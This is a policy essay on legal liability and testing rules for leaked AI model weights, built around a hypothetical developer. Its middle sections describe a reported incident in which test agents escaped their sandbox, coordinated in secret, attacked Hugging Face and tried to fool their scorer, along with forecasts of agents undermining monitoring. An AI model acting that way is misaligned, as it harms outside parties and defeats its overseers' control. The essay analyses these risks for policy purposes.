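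This objection is much weaker against strict liability limited to leaks. Making Fernhill pay for harm done with stolen weights would give it no reason to change how its model answers customers' questions about medicine. The liability would make it more expensive to build and keep dangerous models, so a general subsidy could offset the cost more easily. Such liability could still discourage a company from building a valuable model that it could not fully protect, and insurers might refuse to cover thefts by states at a price the company could afford.

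The objection that the thief is the wrongdoer is more serious. In variant A, Fernhill may have done everything experts recommended and still have to pay for a murder committed by a stranger using a file that a foreign state stole. Ramakrishnan cites a 2013 ruling by North Carolina's highest court that merely possessing a lawful but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when another person takes and misuses it. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the thief's guilt does not compensate anyone, and that the developer can spread the cost through prices and insurance. That is a good reason to compensate victims, but a weaker one for making a careful company pay, since a public fund could pay them too.

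The objection is much weaker in the other variants. Fernhill's engineer opened the folder in variant C, and Fernhill's own model caused the leak in variant E. A legislature could therefore make developers strictly liable for model escapes and their own mistakes, but give them a defence when an outsider steals weights that they guarded with proper care. American hazardous waste law does much the same. Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, is open to strict liability for certain egregious behaviour by models, which is the nearest existing support for such a rule in variant E. That opinion may be influential because judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld are the reporters for its project on AI liability (The ALI Adviser, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*).

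Under that compromise, someone injured after a theft from a careful developer could sue only the criminal. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme that would compensate people injured by AI without first making them prove a case against a developer. Under such a scheme, victims of leaked weights could be compensated regardless of how the weights got out.

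## What liability for leaks would lead developers to do

Liability might give developers a new reason to prevent leaks, whereas a public fund could only compensate the victims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual argument that a company that has to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks, test for them and build protections before it releases a powerful model. How much a developer would do depends on how much it would have to pay, and on whether it has cheaper ways to avoid paying, such as hiding the leak.

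### The arithmetic of care

Economists usually start from a model by Steven Shavell, which Alberini and Austin (1999) summarise in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. A firm spends an amount e on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(e), falls as e rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less. If an accident does damage D and the firm must pay for all of it, the firm chooses the e that minimises:

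e + p(e) × D

This sum is also the total cost of precautions and accidents to society, so a firm that pays all of it spends the right amount on precautions. A firm that pays for only part of D spends too little. *Optimal security investment* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) applied the same kind of analysis to firms' spending on data security.

Suppose a package of security measures would cost Fernhill $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. A leak does $10 billion of harm to the public and costs Fernhill itself $1 billion in lost business. The package is worth the one-point fall in risk multiplied by the harm:

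- to society: 0.01 × $11 billion = $110 million a year
- to Fernhill: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year

Society would gladly pay $50 million for this, but Fernhill would be $40 million a year worse off if it did. The law can close the gap by making leaks more expensive for Fernhill:

| What Fernhill must pay after a leak | Total cost of a leak to Fernhill | Yearly value of the package to Fernhill | Does it buy? |
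|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| A $1 million fine | $1.001 billion | $10.01 million | No |
| A $20 million fine | $1.02 billion | $10.2 million | No |
| All the public harm, but it can pay only $3 billion | $4 billion | $40 million | No |
| All the public harm, and it can pay in full | $11 billion | $110 million | Yes |

The $1 million fine, New York's maximum for a first violation, adds $10,000 a year to the value of the package. The $20 million fine, which SB 1047 would have allowed, adds $200,000. The official finding of a violation could plausibly hurt a developer more than the fine, since it may lose the company a government contract or help victims to sue. But even if only a developer without the package suffered these consequences, they would have to cost it $2 billion per leak before the package paid for itself.

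Full liability brings Fernhill much closer to buying the package. Fernhill still refuses when it can pay victims only $3 billion, because the victims bear any harm beyond that, whatever a court awards. It would buy the package if it could pay $4 billion.

These results assume that Fernhill knows its risks, which it doesn't. A haulage company can look up how often its lorries crash, but no developer has lost enough frontier models to calculate a leak rate. If Fernhill's managers believe the chance of a leak is only 0.2% and the package would halve it, even full liability makes the package worth just $11 million a year to them. Any penalty that depends on a leak happening therefore has less effect on managers who underestimate the risk.

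A penalty for missing security doesn't have this weakness, because the company owes it whether or not anything leaks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day a developer fails to follow its own security framework, or $365 million over a year. If the framework included the package, an 11% chance of getting caught without it would be enough to make Fernhill buy it, since 0.11 × $365 million is about $40 million. But the penalty only works if someone inspects the company and the framework includes security measures worth inspecting.

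### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

In the table, Fernhill pays for every leak, as it would under strict liability. Under negligence, it pays victims only if it was careless, and a court that compared the $50 million cost with the $110 million benefit would presumably find it careless to go without the package. If Fernhill can pay victims $3 billion, its expected costs for a year are:

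- without the package, under either rule: 0.02 × $4 billion = $80 million
- with the package, under strict liability: $50 million + 0.01 × $4 billion = $90 million
- with the package, under negligence: $50 million + 0.01 × $1 billion = $60 million

Fernhill therefore skips the security package under strict liability, because the package would only halve the chance of a ruinous bill. It buys the package under negligence, because with good security it would not have to pay for a leak. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) draws on Shavell for the general result that firms that could not pay for the harm they might do may take more care under negligence, while firms with ample assets may take more under strict liability.

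The advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. Half the leaks that happen without the package would have happened with it. If victims must prove that the package would have stopped their particular leak, Fernhill can expect to pay for only half of its leaks. Its expected cost without the package then falls from $80 million to $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would spend with the package, so it skips the package. A court could restore the incentive to adopt it by letting a jury infer that the missing security caused the leak.

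A negligence rule also affects only the precautions that a court can recognise and judge. Fernhill could reduce the danger in ways that no judge would think to ask about, or by not building the model. Once Fernhill has the package, the public still bears an expected harm of 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year. If the model earns $60 million a year after all of Fernhill's own costs, Fernhill will keep it under a negligence rule, but would give it up under strict liability if it could pay for the harm in full. This is the best economic argument for proposals like Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, which would hold developers to the standard for unusually dangerous activities. But giving up the model is a mistake if the public gains more from using it than Fernhill can charge.

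Compulsory insurance could fix the incentives of a firm that can pay only $3 billion. If Fernhill had to insure all $10 billion of public harm, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the package and $100 million with it. Fernhill would buy the package because it would save $100 million on the premium and $10 million on its own expected loss. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company with $3 billion has little reason to insure the next $7 billion, which protects only other people.

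The premium also has to depend on Fernhill's security. An insurer that cannot tell whether Fernhill has the package must charge the same premium either way, and then the package is worth only $10 million to Fernhill again. An insurer would need something like the much fuller safety documentation that Kierans and colleagues propose for AI developers, which is modelled partly on nuclear energy and aviation software.

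Few insurers may be willing to cover leaks. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, a single leak would use up ten years of everyone's premiums, and one flaw in software they all use could cause several leaks at once. American polluters had similar trouble getting insurance. Alberini and Austin quote a 1987 government study in which insurers complained that strict liability for hazardous waste had made pollution insurance harder to get. The insurers also claimed that it weakened the incentive to take care, since a careful firm was liable anyway, but industry representatives said in the same study that firms had become more careful. The insurers' claim about care is partly right for a firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it regardless, but it is wrong for a firm that can pay, because care still makes accidents rarer.

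### Hiding a leak

A developer that finds evidence of a theft can report it or keep quiet. It will be tempted to keep quiet if reporting costs more than the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of being found out. Suppose Fernhill learns in variant A that hackers have copied its weights, no copy has surfaced, and it puts the chance of discovery at 25%. If reporting would cost it $20 million, the penalty for hiding the theft has to exceed:

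$20 million ÷ 0.25 = $80 million

Higher liability gives a developer more reason to prevent leaks, but also more reason to hide any that happen. If Fernhill expects that reporting a leak would lead to claims that take all of its $3 billion, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $12 billion, which Fernhill could not pay. Because it can lose at most $3 billion, and hidden leaks are discovered only a quarter of the time, hiding the leak has an expected cost of $750 million, compared with $3 billion for reporting it.

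Strict liability gives careful developers more reason to hide leaks than negligence does, since even a company with excellent security has to pay after reporting one. Under negligence, a careful company can report a leak and defend its record, but a careless one has as much reason to hide it as under strict liability. Reporting also helps victims prove whose model a criminal used, which is their hardest task.

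The main counterargument is that large leaks are hard to hide. In most of Fernhill's variants, thousands of people already have the file. Even in variant A, the investigators and engineers who discovered the theft know about it, and the thieves may publish the file at any time. Fernhill could more easily hide the cause of a leak, for example by blaming hackers when its own engineer left a folder open. Penalties on individual executives and protection for whistleblowers would help where a fine on the company cannot, because a manager who might go to prison cares less about saving the company money.

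A company can also avoid finding out about a leak. Laube and Böhme (2016) modelled a regulator that audits firms and punishes them for failing to report breaches, but whose audits cannot distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it. They concluded that it may be hard to set a penalty that benefits society, even on optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses. This is an argument for requiring developers to have access logs and alarms for model weights, so that failing to monitor for leaks is itself a violation.

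In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found a different distortion in a related model, where firms that must report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them. For weights, detection is unusually valuable while the thieves are still copying, particularly if a cap on outgoing data slows them down, but much less valuable once they have the whole file.

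The law can also make reporting cheaper. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) argues that leniency for people who report themselves saves the state the cost of catching them and replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one. In the example above, the state could set the penalty at $80 million for a hidden leak and $19 million for a reported one. Fernhill would report, because hiding the leak has an expected cost of $20 million. It would still expect to pay almost as much for a leak as before, so it would have nearly the same reason to prevent one.

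Leniency should reduce what the company owes the state, but not what it owes victims, who would otherwise bear the loss. But where fines are as small as New York's and damages might run to billions, a lower fine will not persuade a company to report a leak. A legislature could offer more by protecting companies that report promptly from punitive damages, or by stopping claimants from using the report as evidence. It could also withhold both benefits from a company that reported only after journalists began asking about the leak.

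### Testing sooner and sharing less

If a leak is more expensive when the model is untested, the developer has a reason to finish its tests sooner. Assume that Fernhill's tests take six months after training ends, and that leaking an untested model costs it $500 million more than leaking a tested one. At a leak risk of 2% a year, the chance of a leak during those months is about 1%. Finishing in three months would halve it:

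0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million

That might pay for some extra staff and computers. If the only difference between leaking a tested and an untested model were a $1 million fine, the saving would be $5,000. Treating a leak as an unauthorized release therefore does little to speed up testing unless the penalty is very large.

A large penalty for leaking an untested model gives companies a reason to finish the tests but not to do them well. A company in a hurry can run an easy set of questions and declare the model tested. Liability can also discourage honest testing, because a bad result proves that the company knew about the danger. This is another reason for courts to expect strong security for untested models.

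Developers could also keep fewer copies of the weights. If each copy has an independent 0.4% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is just under 2% with five copies and about 0.8% with two. Cutting three copies would reduce Fernhill's expected losses by about $12 million a year if it bore only its own losses, and by about $47 million if it also had to pay victims up to $3 billion. This is probably the most welcome effect of liability, because deleting a file costs almost nothing. But having fewer copies can slow research, and a company with too few backups might lose the model in a fire. A developer that serves customers from many data centres can cut far fewer copies.

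Sharing weights with outside testers creates a harder conflict. Giving a tester a copy might raise the yearly risk of a leak by 0.1 percentage points. This would cost Fernhill $1 million a year per tester if it pays only its own losses, and $4 million if it must also pay victims up to $3 billion. The public gets most of the benefit of independent testing, so a developer facing heavy liability will invite fewer testers than the public would want. It may also exaggerate the danger to keep critics away. *Model weight leak*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's catalogue of AI risks, adds that it is harder to tell who leaked the weights when more people have access. This makes it harder for the developer to recover its costs from the tester responsible.

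But most outside testing doesn't require giving testers a copy of the weights. Testers can question the model through an interface, and those who need to fine-tune it or examine its internal workings can do so on the developer's machines. This keeps the weights in one place but makes the testing less independent, because the developer can watch the tests and slow them down. If a tester needs its own copy, the law could excuse the developer from liability for a leak of that copy, provided the tester met a security standard and accepted responsibility for it. An unconditional exemption would go too far, because it would leave the developer with no reason to avoid a careless tester. If the law requires outside testing, the developer can't respond to liability by cancelling it, but can still choose where the testers work.

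### What happens if leaks are free

A law that punishes untested releases but attaches no penalty to leaks invites variant F, the staged leak. As under an approval law, the temptation is greatest for a company that gains more from spreading its model than from selling it. If waiting for the remaining tests would cost it $80 million in delay, and a regulator has a 10% chance of proving the plan, the penalty for a staged leak has to exceed:

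$80 million ÷ 0.10 = $800 million

Deliberate leaks by developers may be rare. Several people would have to keep the secret, and any of them could expose the others or demand money. Respectable customers would hesitate to build products on stolen weights without a licence. But if the company loses nothing from a leak, even a small gain could tempt a manager, and outsiders may only be able to speculate about whether the leak was deliberate, as they did about Meta and Mistral.

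The law can prevent staged leaks without punishing every theft victim. Managers can make a staged leak look like carelessness, such as a folder left open, but they can hardly make it look like a theft from a well-guarded system, because proper security would keep their chosen thief out. A penalty for careless security therefore applies to managers even when nobody can prove they planned the leak, while a careful victim pays nothing. To deter them, the penalty has to exceed what they gain by skipping the tests. If they gain $80 million, a guaranteed fine of $20 million would still leave them $60 million ahead.

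### Evidence from stolen personal data

Nobody can yet measure how liability affects weight leaks, but researchers have studied how American firms responded to data breach laws. In 2003, states began requiring firms to tell people when their personal data had been stolen or exposed, and every state now does. Like liability, these laws make a breach more expensive for the firm, which has to send notices, face angry customers and risk lawsuits.

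The best-known study is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). States adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not. They used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, for each state and half-year from 2002 to 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

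Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways a breach disclosure law might reduce identity theft. Firms may protect data better, and consumers who receive a notice may protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records. Only the first can carry over to weights, because the future victim of a cyberattack cannot disable Fernhill's leaked model. The 6.1% reduction therefore probably overstates what a similar law would achieve for leaks.

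*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used archived records of 213,810 companies' websites to find out how old their server software was. Hackers know the flaws in old software, and firms that used it were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, companies based there used software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, or about ten days newer in one estimate. Companies with the 1,000 most popular websites moved to software about a month newer.

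The effect was strongest among larger firms, which is mildly encouraging for AI, since the companies with the most dangerous weights are large. But installing a free update is about the easiest precaution a firm can take. If a law leads firms to do that ten days or even a month sooner, that gives little reason to expect that they would build an isolated network or slow down their own researchers.

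Murciano-Goroff also describes an earlier finding by Miller and Tucker that firms encrypted more data in states that excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted files. Firms evidently respond to the exact terms of an exemption. If an AI law protected developers who kept weights in dedicated hardware, developers would probably buy the hardware, even if it wasn't the best use of their money.

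Later studies of the notification laws had different results. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, examined breaches from 2005 to 2019 and found no fall in their number or size. Like Romanosky and colleagues, they found less identity theft in the early years, but the effect disappeared over the full period. The recorded number of breaches can rise while the true number falls, because a notification law makes firms reveal breaches they would otherwise have hidden, as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out years earlier. This weakens the breach count more than the identity theft figures, which come from victims' own reports.

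*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effect of each provision of these laws separately. It used FTC reports since 2000 and compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before adoption. Basic notification laws and a right for victims to sue each reduced reports of identity theft by about 3–5%. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, as did applying the laws to encrypted data. Requiring firms to disclose breaches they considered low-risk increased reports by about 5%.

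The finding on regulators is the most useful one for AI. A government office can investigate a theft of weights and order other developers to fix the same flaw, and it needs to watch only a few companies. The harm from reporting low-risk breaches is less worrying for AI. Consumers who receive dozens of notices may stop reading them, but thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough for a regulator to read every report.

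The threat to their reputation may give developers less reason to prevent leaks than lawmakers hope. In 2014, hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the American hardware chain Home Depot. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared sales over 20 weeks around the disclosure at 188 Home Depot shops that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles and 114 that did not. They reasoned that angry customers could leave only if they had another shop to go to. They found no sign of lower sales at the shops with a rival nearby.

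The study is less conclusive than its title suggests. Its margin of error for sales is about 18 percentage points, so it could have missed a substantial fall. The estimate for customer visits has a smaller margin, about 6 points, and also shows no fall. Banks and governments that buy access to a model may ask harder questions about security than Home Depot's shoppers do. But they don't lose anything directly when the weights leak, whereas Home Depot's customers lost their own card numbers. The $1 billion that Fernhill loses in the example may therefore be too high, which would strengthen the case for legal liability.

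There is also some evidence that larger penalties work better. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) followed firms that had suffered breaches between 2005 and 2016, and found that policies that made a breach more expensive reduced a firm's later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. This is much larger than the other estimates, partly because it is the top of a range. It also measures only what firms did after a first breach, and a similar improvement by AI developers would come too late if the first leak were the dangerous one.

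### Evidence from toxic spills

Strict liability for hazardous waste is a closer parallel, because the polluter pays for harm to strangers. By 1987, twenty-seven American states had made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites that the federal Superfund programme did not cover, and by 1995 forty had. The other states required proof of negligence or had no such law. Alberini and Austin compared accidents across the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1995, using reports to the Environmental Protection Agency.

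In their first results, from the 1998 study, states with strict liability generally had 30–70% more toxic spills than states with negligence rules, after allowing for how much industry each had. Supporters of strict liability would expect fewer. In the 1999 study, they counted people injured by spills, and strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries after they allowed for fixed differences between states.

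One explanation is that states with many spills adopt strict liability because of them. To account for this, Alberini and Austin estimated how likely each state was to adopt strict liability, given its past spills, industry, politics and other characteristics. They then used that likelihood in place of the actual law when they analysed the injuries, and found that strict liability was associated with fewer injuries rather than more. Within the states that had adopted it, injuries fell by only about 10% in five years.

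This finding deserves only moderate confidence because its direction changes with the statistical method. The reversal is still a useful warning for anyone who later compares AI laws. The places with the most AI developers are likely to have both the strictest laws and the most leaks, and critics will be able to blame the laws for the leaks. With only a handful of large developers, researchers may never have enough cases to separate the effect of the laws from the effect of having more developers.

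The 1999 study also found that injuries in strict-liability states rose with the number of small manufacturing plants but not large ones, while injuries in negligence states rose with the number of large plants. Alberini and Austin suspected that big companies under strict liability were passing risky work to small ones with little to lose. In a later version of the paper, Austin and Alberini (2001) concluded more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that strict liability had not necessarily increased the number of such firms.

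The 1999 paper describes an extreme example from before these state laws. In 1973 Allied Chemical moved production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. The plant polluted the James River, and pesticide dust covered its floor. Regulators fined the small company $3.8 million, but it never paid because it was worth $32 by then.

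A company worth $32 could not train a frontier model, which limits this kind of evasion in AI, but it could store one. A developer that faced billions in liability for leaks might move its weights to a thinly funded subsidiary or an outside host and argue that the host had lost them. To prevent this, the law would have to keep the developer liable for every copy it hands over for storage, or require whoever holds the copy to carry enough insurance to cover the liability.

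## Testing before weights can leak and after they have

Fernhill's weights could leak untested because they existed for months before any law required Fernhill to finish the tests. A legislature could shorten that period by requiring the tests earlier, either during training or before the company's own staff use the model. Heavy liability might also speed up testing, but a deadline works even if managers think a leak is unlikely.

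### The case against waiting for release

In January 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued for earlier checks in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It said that a model used inside a company could sabotage later AI research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, so tests just before release would come too late to catch it. METR also objected that when a company develops a model in secret and announces it only on release, the public bears the risk without knowing about it.

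METR compared powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. The comparison supports a duty to secure models more directly than a duty to test them, because a laboratory that secures anthrax already knows what it does. A developer may not know what its model can do until it runs tests, which is a reason to run some of them early.

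### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026, some of them escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which are separate running copies of a model, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

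The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own models only on 20 July. An earlier sign came on 27 June, when an alert led OpenAI staff to a test in which agents were misusing internal software, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, the company made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

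A requirement to test models before release would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI built it for internal research and did not intend to release it. Nor would the federal government's voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, which the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes as a pre-release framework. Requiring tests before first internal use might not have helped much either, because agents first got unauthorised internet access in May, during training, and the attack happened during a test, which laws of this kind usually exempt.

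The test also created the opportunity for the attack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it puts around its products. A law that requires such tests earlier and more often will create more such opportunities, so it should also require the developer to contain and monitor the model during the tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, though it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

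#### Whether any weights left OpenAI

No weights are known to have left OpenAI. Its public summary reports no such transfer, but does not expressly rule one out. In *…but have the weights left the server?*, a commentator demanded that OpenAI show that the model had not left a copy running elsewhere, while conceding that this seemed unlikely. One reader replied that a large model needs so much computing power that the owner of the machines would probably notice it running. That is a good reason to doubt that a copy is running in secret, but it does not rule out a stored copy, which needs only disk space.

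The demand is reasonable, because the agents got other things out, including a secret key to one of OpenAI's internal services. The weights of a large model would take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, far more than a key, so records of outgoing traffic could probably show whether they were taken. The outside investigation could not determine this. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that it covered nothing after 13 July, although agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems. Casar also wrote that OpenAI had not explained what became of the credentials and data its models took. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked for information. The European Commission has also made inquiries.

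If no weights leaked, even a wider definition of "release" would not have covered the incident, although it harmed Hugging Face.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the greatest danger lies inside the AI company. Cotra expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep running there secretly, and fears that they could then weaken the company's monitoring and influence the models it trains next. This forecast goes well beyond what happened in July, when the agents were mostly trying to deceive a scoring program rather than people. If the forecast is even partly right, tests before release would come too late, and keeping the weights from outsiders would not be enough.

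### How long weights stay untested under each trigger

Suppose Fernhill starts training in month 0 and passes 10^26 operations in month 3. Training ends in month 6, staff start using the model in month 8, and Fernhill plans to release it in month 12. Ignore for now the time that testing takes, and assume that Fernhill always tests on the last lawful day:

| Trigger | Tests due | Time weights exist before any tests | Time the finished model can go untested |
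|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Month 0, on a smaller model | The whole period, since only the smaller model gets tested | No limit |
| Passing 10^26 operations | Month 3 | 3 months | No limit |
| The same, then monthly until training ends | Months 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 3 months | None |
| First internal use | Month 8 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Release | Month 12 | 12 months | 6 months |

At the start of training, the weights are random numbers, so there is nothing to test. A developer can still train a smaller model in the same way and test that. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it ran smaller experiments to check how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. These results are only a forecast for the larger model, which may have abilities the smaller one lacks.

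One clear advantage of the compute threshold is that a company cannot avoid it by delaying a model's use or release, because every large training run must pass it before finishing. A test at the threshold would soon be out of date, though, so the rule also needs a test when training ends.

Moving the trigger for testing from release to first internal use would cut the time a finished model can go untested from six months to two. If the chance of a leak is 2% a year, the chance that a finished model leaks before it is tested would fall from about 1% to about 0.3%. The weights would be just as easy to steal, but a stolen model would more often have been tested.

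A law aimed only at cases like LLaMA could require tests before the developer sends weights to anyone outside the company, with an exception for outsiders who need the weights to run those tests. This rule would cover most handovers in variant D, but not a theft from Fernhill's own servers.

### What earlier tests cost

Testing a half-trained model can give misleading results. OpenAI's reviews found that its agents tried to probe the limits of their environment more often as one of the training runs behind the July incident progressed, so an early test could have missed most of the problem. Much of a model's behaviour also develops in the last stage of training, after it has learned to predict text. A model tested before this stage may answer every dangerous question because it hasn't yet been trained to refuse. That result would misrepresent the finished model but be quite informative about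 a leaked copy, since whoever holds the copy can remove the refusals.

Repeated tests are also expensive. Fernhill spends $200 million on computing power over six months of training, or about $1.1 million a day. If it stops for two weeks in each of months 3, 4 and 5, the idle machines cost:

3 × 14 days × $1.1 million ≈ $46 million

Fernhill can avoid most of this by giving the machines other work, or by saving a copy of the weights and testing that while training continues. If it tests a saved copy, the results will apply to a model two weeks out of date, and Fernhill will have another file to guard. Saved copies are easy to overlook. OpenAI had reported the models in the July family shut down and their weights locked away by 23 July, but six days later it found another saved version still running.

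The full tests take even longer, and Fernhill needs six months for them after training ends. A rule requiring all of them before internal use would keep its staff from using the model until month 12 instead of month 8. The law could accept a shorter set of tests before internal use, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and attempts to escape control, and leave the rest until release.

Each outside tester adds another place where something can go wrong. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) describes two incidents in outside tests of OpenAI models. At Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. At Irregular, a testing company, a wrong setting and a security flaw let models reach the internet. Neither incident is known to have involved a loss of weights. Testing on the developer's own machines would reduce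 the number of copies, but as OpenAI found, it does not ensure that the model stays contained.

### What tests can still do after a leak

Once Fernhill's weights are on the file-sharing network, tests cannot bring them back, but the results can help people protect themselves. The results help most against cyberattacks, because a software company that fixes a flaw protects its users from every copy of the model. In July, OpenAI published early findings a day after it connected its models with the attack, so that defenders would know what such models could do. It also reported the flaws its models had found in another company's software, and the two companies worked together on fixes.

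After a leak, Fernhill could do the same on purpose, using the model to search widely used software for flaws and reporting them before people with leaked copies found them. It would have a good chance of finding many of them first, because it knows the model and has far more computing power than most people who downloaded it. It could also let trusted security teams use the model without its usual restrictions, as attackers would.

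If a test shows that a model gives real help with biological weapons, the result is harder to act on because there is no quick fix to distribute. The government could still warn hospitals and ask companies that make custom DNA to check orders more carefully. A reassuring result would also be useful because officials could concentrate on other dangers.

Tests can also help a court decide whether the leak contributed to an injury. If Fernhill's model could plan the attack and no freely available model could, the victim's case is much stronger. But later tests are poor evidence of carelessness, because they show what the model could do, not what Fernhill knew when it stored the weights.

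For any of these purposes, the testers must examine the model as a criminal would run it. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers could reduce its models' tendency to break into computer systems during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. A leaked copy comes with neither, so Fernhill would learn little about how the copy behaves from testing its finished product.

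### A duty to finish the tests

A testing mandate tied to release may give Fernhill no reason to finish its tests after a leak, especially if it cancels the launch. A legislature could therefore separately require Fernhill to send the regulator its existing results within 72 hours of discovering the leak, and to complete the most urgent tests within 30 days, starting with those for biological weapons.

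A 30-day deadline would be demanding but probably possible to meet. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident 36 days after admitting its part, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. Those reports covered past events, though, and tests for biological weapons may take longer because experts do not agree on the methods. The regulator should be able to extend the deadline if Fernhill hands over what it has.

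Fernhill should not be the only tester, because bad results would help its victims sue. It should not choose all the other testers either. Casar objected that OpenAI had picked its own investigators and given them six days of supervised access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was sensible, but it means nobody outside OpenAI can test the model without the company's permission.

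The duty should therefore require Fernhill to keep the exact version that leaked and let testers chosen by the regulator run it on Fernhill's machines. A government laboratory could download the leaked copy instead, but somebody may have altered or compressed it. If the developer has gone bankrupt or refuses to cooperate, the leaked copy may be the only one available.

The main objection to sharing the results is that they could guide people who want to misuse the model. Thousands of people have Fernhill's model, and most of them do not know what it does best. If the regulator announced that it gives real help with a biological weapon, the few dangerous people among them would learn which capability to try. If the regulator published only reassuring results, they could infer nearly as much from its silence about a model.

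The regulator could instead publish the same brief notice after every leak, confirming which model was involved and that testing was under way, and send the detailed results only to people who can act on them. How widely it shares them should depend on the danger. Warnings about cyberattacks should go out widely once fixes are ready, because attackers can run the model to find out whether it writes working attack code, and thousands of organisations may need to patch their software. Results about biology should go only to the small number of laboratories, companies and officials that need them, because someone with no training in biology cannot easily tell whether the model's advice is right.
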